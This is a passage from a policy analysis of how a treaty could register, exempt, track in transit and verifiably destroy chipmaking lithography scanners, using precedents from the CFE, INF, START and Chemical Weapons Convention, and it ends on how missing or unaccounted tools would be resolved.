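If the treaty limits chips instead of scanners, counting idle machines won't remove the reserve. The treaty could still make the reserve slower to use by requiring owners to disconnect any scanner that has been idle for a year and let inspectors seal it. Reconnecting and requalifying the machine would then take weeks, and the other countries would know as soon as inspectors found the seals broken or received a notice. Owners would object that they need to respond quickly when demand recovers. The delay would hurt them, but less than having to scrap an immersion scanner worth tens of millions of euros because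 of a bad year. A rule that forced owners to use their scanners or lose them would also encourage them to print wafers nobody wanted.

### One scanner in three countries

Suppose Port Alder Semiconductor, the fab in the earlier invented entry, buys its immersion scanner from the leasing company and sells it to a refurbisher in State B. The refurbisher later sells it to a fab in State C. The registry lists the scanner as number 1004170, with projection optics P-3308.

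| Date of notice | What the country reports | Status afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2028 | State A: dismantling will start on 17 April | Operating |
| 17 May | State A: the crates left on 15 May | In transit, on A's account |
| 2 June | State B: unpacking will start on 9 June | In transit, on A's account |
| 12 June | State B: frame 1004170 and optics P-3308 have arrived | In assembly, on B's account |
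| 4 September | State B: packing will start on 18 September | In assembly |
| 2 October | State B: the frame left on 29 September with optics P-3308 | In transit, on B's account |
| 20 October | State C: unpacking will start on 27 October | In transit, on B's account |
| 30 October | State C: frame 1004170 has arrived with optics P-2954 | Installed, on C's account, with a query about the optics |
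| 18 January 2029 | State C: production started on 15 January | Operating |

The notice of 2 October is false. The refurbisher had replaced P-3308 with P-2954, a set from its own stores, but gave State B's authority the old number. The fab in State C read the number on the optics while unpacking and reported it. According to the registry, P-3308 has left State B without arriving anywhere, and P-2954 is in State C although it should still be on a shelf in State B.

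The false report could be a mistake by a clerk who copied the old papers, in which case inspectors will find P-3308 in the refurbisher's stores. But it could also help someone build an unlisted scanner, because the registry would show a set of optics inside a listed machine abroad while that set was free to use.

If the registry had matched only frames, it would have closed the transfer without a query. The treaty body learned of the mismatch a month after the crates left State B. If it had listed unmatched reports only twice a year, on the IAEA's timetable, State B might not have received the query until the end of March 2029, when the scanner would already have been running for ten weeks.

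The check depends on State C reporting honestly. If the fab there had helped the refurbisher and reported P-3308, the two reports would have matched, and only an inspector at the unpacking could have found that the scanner differed from them. Unpacking is a good time to inspect because the scanner is in pieces and an inspector can read a number without stopping production. Sales within one country all have the same weakness, because a single national authority sends both reports. Inspectors should therefore attend more of the unpackings in countries that build their own scanners.

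### Prior notice and expansion plans

Chipmakers will worry that these notices reveal their plans. A competitor that learns of an order for 20 immersion scanners can estimate how much capacity the buyer is adding and when it will be ready. The news could also move share prices.

Countries already have to give the IAEA preliminary design information for a new nuclear facility as soon as anyone decides to build it, and a completed questionnaire at least 180 days before construction starts. Baker finds that protecting commercial secrets was one of the pressures in negotiations over nuclear verification. Even so, nearly all countries agreed to disclose the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union shared those of their nuclear weapon bases.

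The comparison is limited because Baker's examples mostly concern the locations of sites, and chipmakers' sites are well known. Chipmakers keep the timing and size of their next expansion secret, and that secrecy loses its value once the new machines are running. A chipmaker might therefore let an inspector into its clean room but refuse to announce an order two years ahead.

Early notice of an order also gives inspectors very little, because they can't inspect a machine that doesn't exist, so under the deadlines above each toolmaker's country reports only a total of orders. When assembly begins, the treaty body needs the frame number and the class of scanner, but the customer's name could stay sealed until the notice of packing. By then the fab's building is usually standing, and suppliers and local officials know that equipment is coming, so 14 days' notice reveals little.

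A toolmaker's total orders would reveal less about ASML's customers than about those of a small toolmaker. If a Chinese company had only one buyer for its immersion scanners, a total of 20 orders would reveal that buyer's plans even if the report didn't name it. The treaty could let such a company report its orders in bands, such as 1 to 10 or 11 to 25. Other countries would then have a less exact warning of a build-up, but they would still receive a separate notice for each scanner when its assembly began.

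## Demonstration, research, spare and in-transit tools

Many scanners are not printing chips for sale. Toolmakers keep some for tests and customer trials, research centres develop new processes on others, and dozens more are in pieces at a factory or in crates. If the treaty limits the number of scanners, the owners of these machines will ask for exemptions. The request is reasonable, since a machine in a crate makes no chips, but an exempt scanner can be identical to one that counts toward the limit. If the treaty allowed a state 100 immersion scanners plus any number "for research", the state could call a new hall beside its largest fab a research centre, put 20 scanners there and use them to print the fab's critical layers.

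The treaty could exclude a demonstration, research, spare or in-transit tool from the registry, list it without counting it against the limit, or count it in full. A listed tool would appear in the country's declared total, whether or not it counts against the limit.

### Where these machines are

The first prototype of ASML's high-numerical-aperture EUV scanner is a demonstration system in Veldhoven in the Netherlands. Chipmakers and suppliers can use it at a laboratory that ASML and the Belgian research centre imec opened there in June 2024 (ASML, 2024). According to imec's *Preparing High NA EUV for high-volume manufacturing*, chipmakers develop private uses for the machine before their own production fabs have one. Silicon Semiconductor reports that imec has since installed a newer model, which it expected to have fully qualified by the fourth quarter of 2026. The Veldhoven laboratory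 was to stay open until then.

When the laboratory opened, ASML and imec expected mass production with these scanners in 2025 or 2026, but ASML now expects it to start in 2027. A fixed end date for a research exemption would therefore have been hard to set correctly.

The Albany NanoTech Complex in New York State already offers standard EUV lithography and planned to add a high-aperture scanner in late 2026. Parts had arrived and engineers were assembling them in the clean room, according to NY Creates' *Governor Hochul Celebrates Official Opening of Major New R&D Center*. NY Creates says the first major tool engineers began installing was a coater-developer from Tokyo Electron, so a coater-developer beside an empty bay can have an innocent explanation. Several organisations share the site, so the registry would have to name one operator for each scanner. For example, Natcast, a non-profit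 that the US government had chosen to run its national chip research centre, opened an EUV facility there in July 2025 (Natcast, 2025).

ASML sold 179 EUV and immersion scanners in 2025, so if each spends four months in final assembly, about 60 are there at any time. If 280 scanners a year each take four weeks to ship, about 21 are in transit. ASML also refurbishes around 30 systems a year. If each takes six months, about 15 are in its workshops, though many belong to older classes that the registry wouldn't cover. Together these come to roughly 5% of the assumed fleet of 1,950, so exempting them all would leave a noticeable gap even if nobody cheated.

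The number of crated scanners waiting for a clean room is harder to estimate, because the wait depends on the buyer's building plans. A chipmaker that expects tighter export controls has a good reason to take delivery early.

### What the conventional forces treaty left out

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe limited tanks, other armoured combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. In the text hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, Article III excluded seven groups of equipment from these limits. The table includes related conditions from Articles IX and XII.

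| Equipment left out | Condition |
|---|---|
| In manufacture, including factory tests | No ceiling |
| Used only for research and development | No ceiling |
| In historical collections | No ceiling |
| Awaiting disposal | At most eight declared sites; at most 250 items or 1% of the state's holdings, whichever is greater |
| Awaiting export or being refurbished for it | Away from declared sites, or at no more than ten named in the previous year's data exchange and distinguishable from counted equipment; no ceiling |
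| Held by internal security forces | Only certain armoured vehicles and helicopters; at most 1,000 infantry fighting vehicles |
| Crossing the treaty area | Journey starts and ends outside the area; at most seven days inside it in total |

Every exclusion also had to fit the state's "normal practices". If a state had kept about 50 tanks for research for years and then claimed 500, it could fail this test, according to the analysis in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article III*. The state had to prove that its equipment qualified, but other states could demand an explanation only after an unusually high number had appeared in more than two consecutive annual data exchanges. A state could therefore keep the extra equipment for two years before it had to explain it.

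The export exclusion caused the most obvious trouble. Ukraine declared no equipment as awaiting export in 1992 and more than 700 items in 1997, according to a US compliance report summarised in Boese's *CFE Compliance Report Issued; Treaty Adaptation Talks Continue*. The US government saw no sign that Ukraine was using the items as a stockpile. Belarus's case looked worse because in 1996 it claimed almost 300 tanks as awaiting export, then exchanged almost 150 of them for tanks in active units.

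This exclusion restricted where the equipment could be but not how much there was, while the disposal exclusion restricted both. Under Article VI, one state could hold at most 53,650 limited items of all kinds, so even the largest army could have had only 536 awaiting disposal. Ukraine's 700 would have exceeded that limit.

States also used methods outside Article III to keep equipment out of the count. Russia left more than 180 armoured vehicles out of its 1997 data by marking them as ambulances, which the treaty's definitions exempted. By the time the treaty was signed, the Soviet Union had moved 6,289 items to naval infantry, coastal defence and similar units, which it said the limits did not cover. The United States and others suspended ratification until Moscow made new pledges in June 1991, according to FAS. NATO negotiators had similarly argued that naval insignia on a fighter's tail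 would not stop it from fighting over land.

The US report judged the violations it listed not to be militarily significant, so these gaps did not cause the treaty to fail. They do suggest that a scanner's exemption shouldn't depend on who owns it, because a state can quickly transfer a scanner to a university or defence institute, where it can still print the same chips.

### Test and training items under START

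The American and Russian missile treaties covered test and training items but set separate limits on them. New START allowed each side at most ten test bombers, which could be kept only at flight test centres, according to Atomwaffen A-Z's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*. Test launchers could be kept only at test ranges. Each missile base with silos could have one silo training launcher per missile type based there. The U.S. Department of Defense notes that test and training launchers did not count as deployed but still came under the overall limit of 800.

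The earlier START I put test and training bombers in separate categories, according to the US Department of State's *Definitions Annex*. START II, which never entered into force, would have gone further for launchers of multi-warhead missiles by requiring each side to eliminate or convert them, expressly including those used for tests and training (text hosted by the Aerospace Corporation, 2021).

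A scanner registry should mostly follow the START approach. The table compares the two approaches for each kind of tool.

| Tool | Risk if excluded | Separate limits that could apply | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolmaker's demonstration and test systems | Working scanners pile up at a factory | Named sites and a national ceiling | List without counting, up to the ceiling |
| Research-centre scanners | A fab calls itself a research centre | Ceilings on machines and exposures | List without counting, within both ceilings |
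| Machines in final assembly | Finished machines wait there indefinitely | Named factories and a deadline | List without counting for up to 12 months |
| Refurbishers' stock | Used machines "await buyers" for years | Named workshops and a ceiling | Count in full |
| Crated scanners awaiting a clean room | A reserve builds up | Sealed storage at named sites | Count in full |
| Scanners in transit | The journey never ends | A time limit | Count in full |
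| Eliminated scanners on display, mock-ups | Almost none | None needed | Exclude |

The 12-month deadline for assembly comes from START I, which counted a silo launcher once the hole was dug and the concrete poured, or 12 months after digging began, whichever came earlier. This stopped a state from keeping a silo out of the count by leaving it unfinished. A prototype that takes longer than a year to build could move to the research allowance if it met the conditions. START I also allowed continuous monitoring at certain sites, where inspectors checked departing containers and vehicles. The same check at a scanner factory's gates would make it much harder to ship an uncounted machine.

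Counting all of refurbishers' stock is stricter than the counting rules in the conventional forces treaty, but a used scanner can return to a fab with little work, as Belarus's tanks returned to active units. The burden would be small for a country with few such machines, and the parties could allow for them when setting its limit.

### Limits on research scanners

For research centres, the treaty could limit the number of scanners at each site or the number of wafers they expose, but either limit alone leaves a large gap.

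A limit on the number of scanners at each site is easy to check but barely restricts production. If a site may have two EUV scanners and use them as much as it likes, it could make 13 million large chips a year before defects, at the earlier rate of 110,000 finished wafers per scanner per year and with 60 chips per wafer.

Suppose a site may have any number of scanners but may make only 10,000 wafer exposures a year. That is enough for 40 test wafers a day, 250 days a year. If each finished wafer needs 14 EUV exposures, the site could instead finish 714 wafers, or about 43,000 chips. But it could also install 50 scanners, use each one a little, and start full production the day the state left the treaty.

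With both limits, the site could make at most 43,000 chips a year and keep two machines in reserve. The treaty would also need a national ceiling, since a state could otherwise open 50 research sites. Drafters could start from New START's limit of ten test bombers, but they would have to ask ASML and the research centres how many scanners they need. Inspectors could compare the exposure logs with the pulse counter on the light source and the site's purchases of resist.

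The exposure limit wouldn't work for toolmakers, who have to run new machines heavily to show they are reliable. An EUV scanner at full speed would use up 10,000 exposures in 45 hours. Inspectors could instead check that the factory can't finish a chip. imec's description of the Veldhoven laboratory lists a coater-developer, measuring tools and systems for handling wafers and masks, but no etching or deposition tools. The toolmaker could still print layers for a fab elsewhere, so inspectors would also need to monitor wafers leaving the site.

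Chipmakers' own research scanners should count in full if the same site makes chips for sale. This rule would cover the immersion scanner on trial at SMIC and a high-numerical-aperture machine in a development hall attached to a chipmaker's production fab. Either could be used for production without being moved to another building.

### Spare modules

Tracking projection optics and light sources would not by itself limit how many spares a state may have. Suppose a state with 350 immersion scanners buys 100 extra sets of optics and 100 extra light sources and declares them all. Inspectors would see the stock grow but have no grounds to object. If the state could later make or obtain the frames, stages and other modules, it could assemble 100 more scanners.

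A declared stock ceiling would give inspectors grounds to object much earlier. The stock an owner needs is roughly

spares = replacements per year × delivery time in years.

If one scanner in ten needs a new tracked module each year and delivery takes six months, 350 scanners need about 18 spares, or 5% of the fleet. A ceiling at that level would allow normal repairs and prevent the stock of 100. Small owners would need a minimum allowance, since 5% of six scanners is less than one module. The conventional forces treaty combined a percentage with a fixed number for equipment awaiting disposal, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Article IX* finds the wording unclear on how the two worked together. A scanner treaty could allow two sets of each tracked module or 5% of the fleet, whichever is greater. Toolmakers would need a separate ceiling linked to the number of machines they are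 building.

China would probably object to a ceiling on spare parts. If Washington might cut off parts from ASML at any time, a large stock is a sensible precaution, and a ceiling would leave Chinese fabs more exposed. The ceiling seems fair only if supplier countries promise to keep selling spares to owners who comply. Without that promise, the parties may have to accept larger stocks and let inspectors seal them.

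### Scanners in transit

A scanner in transit stays on the sender's account until it arrives, but if any of its crates go missing, inspectors also need to know which country is responsible for them.

| Stage | On whose account | Who must explain a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Packed at the sender's site | Sender's country | Sender's country |
| Travelling, or waiting in a third country | Sender's country | Sender's country, using the carrier's records |
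| At the receiver's site, awaiting unpacking | Sender's country | Receiver's country for a missing crate; sender's for wrong contents under intact seals |
| Stored unopened | Receiver's country, once it reports the arrival | As above |
| Unpacked, with numbers confirmed | Receiver's country | Receiver's country |

When a tool is only passing through a third country's port, that country should have to let inspectors see the crates, but it shouldn't become responsible for the tool.

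New START limited each journey of a missile between facilities to 30 days, which is a little short for a scanner that has to clear customs. In the hypothetical transfer from State B to State C, the scanner's arrival was reported 31 days after the crates left. The treaty body could send both countries a query after 30 days and record a discrepancy after 45. Anyone who diverted the scanner would need much of that time to reassemble and requalify it, so it would have printed few wafers before inspectors started looking.

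If a strike or customs dispute delayed the crates, the sender could report their location before day 45 and get 30 more days once an inspector had checked the seals. When the extension ended, the crates would have to go into declared storage.

The time limit for moving a scanner should cover the whole trip. New START allowed 30 days for "each transit", so a missile could stop at a permitted facility and begin another 30 days, whereas the conventional forces treaty counted the total days that equipment spent crossing its area. For scanners, a night in a warehouse or a change of carrier shouldn't restart the count. A scanner travels in many crates, so the trip should end only when the frame, optics and light source have all arrived. Otherwise a receiver could report the frame's arrival on time while the optics went to another buyer.

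## Verified destruction of scanners

One country is always responsible for a scanner that moves between two countries, but a scrapped scanner drops out of every country's records and nobody looks for it again. The registry should therefore remove a scanner from its count only after elimination, meaning that the owner has destroyed or disabled it under an agreed procedure and inspectors have confirmed the result. Owners do several other things with old scanners that look like elimination but may leave the machine or its best parts usable.

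| What the owner does | What remains | Treatment in the registry |
|---|---|---|
| Switches the scanner off | A complete machine that could restart within a day or so | Idle; counts |
| Dismantles it | Modules that engineers can put back together | In storage; counts |
| Sells it for parts | Modules with several owners, perhaps in several countries | The frame still counts; tracked modules keep their own records |
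| Scraps it without witnesses | Unknown | Awaiting elimination; counts |
| Eliminates it | Cut and broken pieces | Eliminated; no longer counts |

A false report of scrapping is probably the easiest way for a state to get an undeclared scanner. If the state buys a scanner, the maker has a record of the sale, and if it builds one, it needs optics that very few companies can make. But if it reports an old scanner as scrapped and moves it to a hidden building, it has a complete machine that its engineers already know how to run. Suppose owners report scrapping 20 of the assumed 1,950 EUV and immersion scanners each year, and two of those reports are false. After ten years there would be 20 undeclared scanners. If all of them were immersion models, they could make at most 10 to 20 million working AI chips a year by the earlier estimate.

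Baker expects violations at elimination sites, such as a state falsely reporting that it has melted its AI chips. Inspectors could watch the destruction, and cameras could monitor the site when the inspectors are away. Baker alternatively proposes storing the hardware for a compulsory period so that it is obsolete before anyone destroys it. That might work for AI chips, but a scanner stays useful for decades.

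### How arms-control treaties destroyed weapons

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of roughly 500 to 5,500 km. The two sides had to eliminate 2,692 missiles, 846 American and 1,846 Soviet, according to Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*.

The *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Elimination of the Missile Systems* sets out the steps for each type. For the Soviet SS-20, the Soviet side could first remove the nuclear warhead devices and guidance elements. Just before destruction, an American inspector confirmed the type and number of missiles, and could look inside the launch canisters. The Soviet side then blew up each missile in its canister or burned its stages while an inspector watched. Workers crushed or flattened the front section and destroyed any nozzles and motor cases that had survived. They also cut up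 the launcher and sawed at least 0.78 m off its chassis behind the rear axle. Afterward, both sides confirmed the type and number in writing.

START I set similar rules for long-range weapons in the U.S. State Department's *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Conversion or Elimination* (1996).

| Item | What the owner had to do | When it left the count | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile for a mobile launcher | Burn or blow up any solid fuel left in the stages; crush, blow up or cut up the nozzles and motor cases | After the last step | An inspector and an escort completed a written report |
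| Missile silo | Remove or destroy the door; excavate the silo to at least 8 m or blast it to at least 6 m | After the digging or blasting | The hole stayed visible to satellites for 90 days |
| Road-mobile launcher | Cut up the mechanism that raises the missile; cut at least 0.78 m off the chassis | After the last step | The vehicle could do other work, but nobody could lengthen the chassis again |
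| Heavy bomber | Cut off the tail; separate the wings; cut the fuselage in two where the wings attach | When the tail came off | The remains stayed in view for 90 days or until an inspection |

Both protocols repeatedly require cuts at places that are not assembly joints. A launcher that is only unbolted at its joints can be reassembled. This matters even more for scanners, because manufacturers design them to separate into modules.

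The two sides could verify the elimination of silos by satellite, without inspectors on site. For missiles on mobile launchers, inspectors read each missile's unique identifier and then watched its elimination. Scanners are kept indoors and many are identical, so their elimination should follow the rules for mobile missiles.

START I also had a looser standard for missiles that did not belong to mobile launchers. It did not limit how many of these missiles a country could keep undeployed, or prescribe how to destroy them. *Article-by-Article Analysis*, the official commentary, explains that they stayed under the treaty until their owner had made them "inoperable, precluding their use for their original purpose". New START later relaxed the rules for weapons under numerical limits too. These weapons still left the treaty only under the procedures in New START's protocol, but the Congressional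 Research Service calls those procedures far less demanding than START's and says they gave both countries more flexibility.

A standard that requires only that the scanner be inoperable would help with home-built scanners, whose design the drafters can't know in advance. But it is too weak by itself, because removing one circuit board would meet it, and someone could later replace the board. The treaty could specify a procedure for each known family of scanners and let the builder of a new type propose its own for approval. The INF Treaty similarly let the parties agree on a different procedure if it achieved the same result.

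The treaty must also name every part that the owner has to destroy. According to *Nuclear Arms Reduction*, from the Center for Arms Control, Energy and Environmental Studies at MIPT, the United States held that it could eliminate an MX, a large American missile, by destroying only the first stage and keeping the other stages, the guidance system and the section that carries the warheads. Baker notes that in 2001 Russia disputed whether the United States had destroyed enough stages of one type of missile. A registry that counts scanners by their frames could start the same argument, because an owner might cut up the frame and claim the right to keep the optics.

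### Specialised and standard equipment

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer precedent because it deals with factories as well as weapons. Its *Annex on Implementation and Verification* defines two groups of equipment at a chemical weapons plant. Specialised equipment includes the main production line, the machines that fill weapons, and anything else specially designed for such a plant, such as custom control panels and dedicated spares. Standard equipment is what the chemical industry generally uses, such as ordinary production equipment and fire-fighting gear.

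A state that destroys a chemical weapons plant must destroy both its specialised and its standard equipment, according to *Destruction of Chemical Weapons Production Facilities and Its Verification*, by the OPCW, the organisation that carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention. The state may keep standard equipment if the other parties to the convention approve a plan to convert the plant to a permitted use, or if the plant made only non-chemical parts for munitions. After a conversion, inspectors have unimpeded access to the plant for ten years.

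Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors work from a list of every item to be destroyed, which the state submits in a plan at least 180 days before destruction starts. They witness the work, and the OPCW ends its checks only after confirming that every listed item is gone. If the state and the OPCW can't agree on how to verify the work, inspectors and instruments monitor it continuously, so the state gains little by prolonging the dispute.

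A scanner treaty could use the same kind of inventory but needs a different test for what to destroy. Companies specially designed nearly every module in a scanner, down to the control cabinets, so almost everything would count as specialised. The test could instead be how hard each module is to replace.

### Which modules to destroy

| Module | How hard it is to replace | At elimination |
|---|---|---|
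| Projection optics | Hardest | Cut the housing and break every lens or mirror |
| Stages and their measuring systems | Hard, because overlay depends on them | Cut the moving tables and break the sensors |
| Illuminator | Probably hard, since it also contains precision optics | Break the optics |
| Light source | Few suppliers, but plants already keep spares | Destroy it or keep it as a registered spare |
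| Frame | Easier, but it carries the registry entry | Cut it into two similar pieces away from the joints |
| Pumps, cables, gas modules, control cabinets | Easiest | Release them |

No source ranks the modules this way, so drafters would have to check the order with engineers. The optics seem correctly ranked, since the team behind the Shenzhen EUV prototype struggled most to obtain them. The stages and sensors belong near the top because some Chinese fabs have reportedly upgraded these parts of older immersion scanners without ASML. Anyone making such upgrades could use modules from a supposedly scrapped machine.

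Destroying the modules of a dismantled EUV scanner is useful because salvaged parts, though perhaps not enough for a whole scanner, can save a builder years of work on the modules that are hardest to make. A scanner weighs 180 tons and has 100,000 components, and nobody could build one from spare or scrap parts, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML denies US government report that its EUV chipmaking tool was shipped*. But the Shenzhen prototype reportedly contains salvaged ASML components. These may not have come from EUV machines, and ASML says it has never shipped China any part specially designed for one, according to Shah, Dey and Peverieri's *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*.

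Destroying one module is not enough to eliminate a scanner. The site in the earlier example had 10 frames, 12 sets of optics, 15 light sources and 11 sets of stages, enough for 10 scanners. If it destroys one set of optics, it can still assemble 10. If it destroys a frame instead, it can assemble only nine, but one new frame restores the tenth.

Destroying a scanner reduces a site's capacity for long only if the treaty also limits spare modules. Suppose a site has ten scanners, plus a spare set of optics and a spare set of stages. If it destroys one frame, one set of optics and one set of stages, it needs only a new frame to get back to ten scanners. Without the spares, it would have to replace all three modules.

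### A procedure for scanners

The steps below combine the rules for mobile missiles with an inventory like the one for chemical plants.

1. The owner gives 14 days' notice and lists which modules it will destroy, keep as registered spares or release.
2. Inspectors read the numbers on the frame and the light source and compare them with the entry. If the scanner still works, they watch it expose a test wafer, then seal its covers.
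3. The owner's engineers drain the liquids and gases, wipe the computers and remove the parts on the release list.
4. With inspectors present, the engineers open the covers and take out the optics. An inspector reads the number on the housing and seals it.
5. The engineers move the named modules to a workshop outside the clean room, because cutting metal would spread dust over the other machines. They cut and break the modules while inspectors watch.
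6. Inspectors record the number of each module that the owner destroyed or kept. The team leader and the owner's representative sign the report.
7. The treaty body certifies the elimination and removes the scanner from the count.

The test exposure guards against an owner fitting a broken lens before the visit and keeping the good one. The seals would then prevent a swap before the optics are destroyed, much as INF inspectors prevented one by watching each missile stage continuously until it had burned.

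The registry should close the scanner's entry but keep it, so that the treaty body's computers can flag the number if it reappears. The owner could leave the cut frame and the fragments in a sealed container for 90 days, in case another team wants to examine them. This would replace the period of open display, since a satellite can't recognise a broken lens.

START I gave owners 60 days to finish cutting up a bomber and 180 days to eliminate a silo. Sixty days from the test exposure should be enough for a scanner, and a deadline would stop an owner from keeping a nearly complete machine "under elimination" for years.

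### Protecting optical secrets

Optics makers will not want foreign inspectors to see the shape, coating and position of each lens or mirror. This problem was easier under the missile treaties, because the owner could remove the warhead or guidance equipment before destroying the rest. A scanner's owner cannot remove the optics first, because they are both the most secret part and the part that most needs to be destroyed.

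Inspectors could verify the destruction without seeing inside the housing. They could search a small room, watch the engineers carry in the sealed housing, and wait outside while the owner breaks the optics. The inspectors would then examine and weigh the pieces. If the housing weighed 1,000 kg before and the pieces weigh 995 kg, the owner can't have kept back a 20 kg lens unless it added something of similar weight. The pieces would have to be small enough that nobody could measure the original curve of a lens from them.

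An owner might still fill a genuine housing with ordinary glass. The test exposure and the seals should prevent this if the scanner works. If the scanner no longer works, inspectors could choose a few fragments at random and have a laboratory identify the material. The laboratory might learn something about the coatings, so the optics maker should be able to choose the laboratory from an approved list.

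### A fire, a stripped machine and a museum piece

Under START I, if a country judged that an accident had completely destroyed a missile or bomber, it sent a notice and the item was removed from the count. If the item was only disabled beyond repair, the country still had to eliminate it under the usual procedure, including inspection. The INF Treaty required notice of a loss within 48 hours and let the other side inspect the place where it happened.

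A fab fire rarely destroys every part of a scanner, so the treaty should treat a burned machine as disabled rather than destroyed. Heat and smoke might ruin the lens but leave the stages repairable. Inspectors would look for the number on the frame, account for the optics and watch workers cut up whatever had survived. The rule for total loss might apply if a scanner's crates sank with a ship. If an EUV scanner was being shipped on several planes and one crashed, the owner would still have to account for the crates on the others.

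The second case is a scanner that a fab stripped for spares years ago. Its frame stands in a warehouse, and the optics went into another machine. If inspectors find the optics there, the owner can have the frame cut up and its entry closed. If the owner doesn't know where the optics went, inspectors could still certify the destruction of the frame so that the fab can clear out its warehouse, but the record for the optics should stay open.

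The INF Treaty let each side display up to 15 missiles, 15 canisters and 15 launchers in museums after making them unusable, and gave the other side 60 days to inspect them. START I allowed 30 days for inspection and required the owner to eliminate any item it later took off display.

A scanner could go through the full destruction procedure before it is displayed in a museum. Visitors would lose little, since they could see inside the sawn lens housing, and the museum could support the two halves of the frame inside the original covers. If a museum insisted on an uncut frame, the scanner should stay on the registry. A stepper from the 1990s could be displayed intact, because the treaty would not cover it.

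### What elimination would cost

Inspectors' time is a small part of the cost. If three inspectors spend four days on each scanner and owners destroy 20 a year, the work takes 240 inspector-days, about a tenth of the 2,500 estimated earlier for yearly checks of every covered scanner and its main modules. Inspectors would need to be present for the test exposure, the removal of the optics and the cutting, but seals could secure the scanner in the weeks between these steps.

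Owners could lose the resale value of the scanners they destroy. Suppose a used immersion scanner sells for a quarter of the average new price, or roughly €20 million. If a treaty required a country to destroy 50 of them, the owners would lose about €1 billion. Owners who only want a newer scanner could avoid this loss by selling the old one to another declared site.

Destroying the modules also removes parts that would keep other scanners running, including some that no company makes any more. The treaty could reduce this loss by letting owners keep optics and stages as registered spares, within the ceiling on spare modules, while still requiring them to cut up the frame.

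Handling hazardous materials adds to the cost of destruction, though owners face this cost whenever they scrap a scanner. The lasers in immersion scanners use fluorine, which is toxic, EUV sources leave tin deposits, and breaking glass and coated mirrors makes fine dust. START I let countries remove propellant and explosive devices before the inspection, and scanner owners could similarly clean the machine before cutting begins. Sealing the housing early would also help prevent owners from replacing the optics under the pretext of cleaning them.

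### Scanners scrapped before the treaty

Inspectors cannot witness the destruction of scanners scrapped before the treaty, but states can be asked to declare it. The Chemical Weapons Convention required states to say when and how they had destroyed any old weapons plant, and to declare transfers of production equipment since 1946. For the years before 1970, a state with incomplete records could declare whatever information it still had and explain why the rest was missing. The baseline declaration for scanners could follow the same approach for covered tools that had already been scrapped, and also cover what happened to their optics.

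The best proof would be physical, such as the number on a surviving frame or a set of optics that inspectors find in another registered scanner. A maker's dismantling record is also good evidence if it lists where the modules went and inspectors can check some of them.

A recycler's receipt is weaker evidence of destruction but still useful, whereas an owner's unsupported statement proves almost nothing. If an owner claims to have scrapped a 180-ton EUV scanner but has a receipt for only 20 tons of metal, most of the machine is unaccounted for. Even a receipt for the full weight wouldn't show that the load included the optics.

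This matters most for EUV. ASML counts 314 machines in use worldwide and 26 decommissioned, according to a company document that Jacobs describes in *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China*. The total of 340 is close to the 350 assumed earlier. The document came out of a dispute over whether an EUV machine had reached China, and ASML says none of the 340 is there. The article doesn't explain where the 26 are or what "decommissioned" means. Some may be in storage, and ASML may have used parts of others in newer machines.

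ASML says it can automatically detect any interruption or loss of connection across its EUV fleet. This is good evidence about the 314 machines in use, but it probably gives much less assurance about the other 26, since a dismantled scanner is no longer connected. ASML's claim that customers can't remove or transport an EUV system without its involvement is more helpful. If so, ASML should know where each of the 26 went when it left its bay.

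The treaty body could ask ASML for the frame and optics numbers of the 26 machines and settle each case separately. It would list any machine that still exists as in storage until its owner eliminated it. If ASML had re-used the modules, inspectors would look for them in the machines it named. At three inspector-days each, all 26 cases would take 78 inspector-days. If one of these machines could still run at 60 wafers an hour, half the speed in the first example, it could process 30,000 wafers a year, or 1.8 million large chips, counting defective ones.

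Destruction will be harder to verify for immersion scanners because there are more of them, with more owners, and some of the 343 that the Centre for Technology & Statecraft counts as imports to China may have been scrapped long ago. If the treaty counted every scanner without proof of destruction as still existing, a chipmaker could lose the right to run a working scanner because a recycler had thrown away its invoices. But accepting every claim of destruction would let a state hide as many scanners as it wanted by reporting them as scrapped.

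The treaty could accept claims of destruction supported only by the owner's documents, up to a ceiling such as 2% of the immersion scanners a state declares. For a state that declares 350, the ceiling would be seven. Any further scanners claimed destroyed on this basis would count against the state's limit until it produced a surviving part or a record from someone outside the owner's control.

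## Resolving missing and unaccounted tools

A discrepancy is a difference between the registry and what an inspector or another record shows. Discrepancies can arise when a scanner is scrapped without papers, a clerk mistypes a number, or a government claims that a scanner has reached a country but can't say which scanner. Inspectors start with different evidence in each case, so the treaty shouldn't use one rule for all of them.

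### Four kinds of discrepancy

| Finding | Likely innocent cause | What it could hide | First check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerical error: the entry reads 58231 and the nameplate 58213 | A typing mistake | A second scanner with a similar number | Whether the maker ever used the number 58231 |
| Listed tool absent: bay 14 is empty | A move that nobody reported | A scanner in a hidden fab | The carrier's papers and the maker's service records |
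| Unlisted tool found: a scanner stands in a bay with no entry | A missing arrival notice | A secret purchase or a home-built machine | The numbers on the frame and optics |
| Allegation without a serial number: a government says a scanner is running in a certain city | A rumour, or a different kind of machine | Any violation | Whether all known scanners of that class are where they should be |

Inspectors should treat a mismatched serial number as a clerical error only after they have seen the scanner and the maker has checked both numbers. Otherwise a state could list one scanner, run two with similar numbers, and claim a typing error when someone noticed.

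A scanner missing from one fab and an unlisted scanner found in another may be the same machine, which the owner moved without sending a notice. In that case, the owner has broken the reporting rules but has not hidden a scanner. The treaty body should therefore compare the serial numbers of missing and unlisted tools before it opens separate inquiries.

An allegation without a serial number is the hardest to disprove, because inspectors have no registry entry to check. To disprove it fully, they must account for every machine of that class. This is feasible for EUV scanners, since ASML built all of them except the Chinese prototype. It is much harder for immersion scanners, which have more makers and a second-hand market.

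### Why the count should match exactly

Nuclear inspectors call a gap in the accounts "material unaccounted for", or MUF. The US Department of Energy gives the formula

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE,

where PB is the stock that someone physically counted or measured at the start of a period, X is what arrived, Y is what left, and PE is the measured stock at the end.

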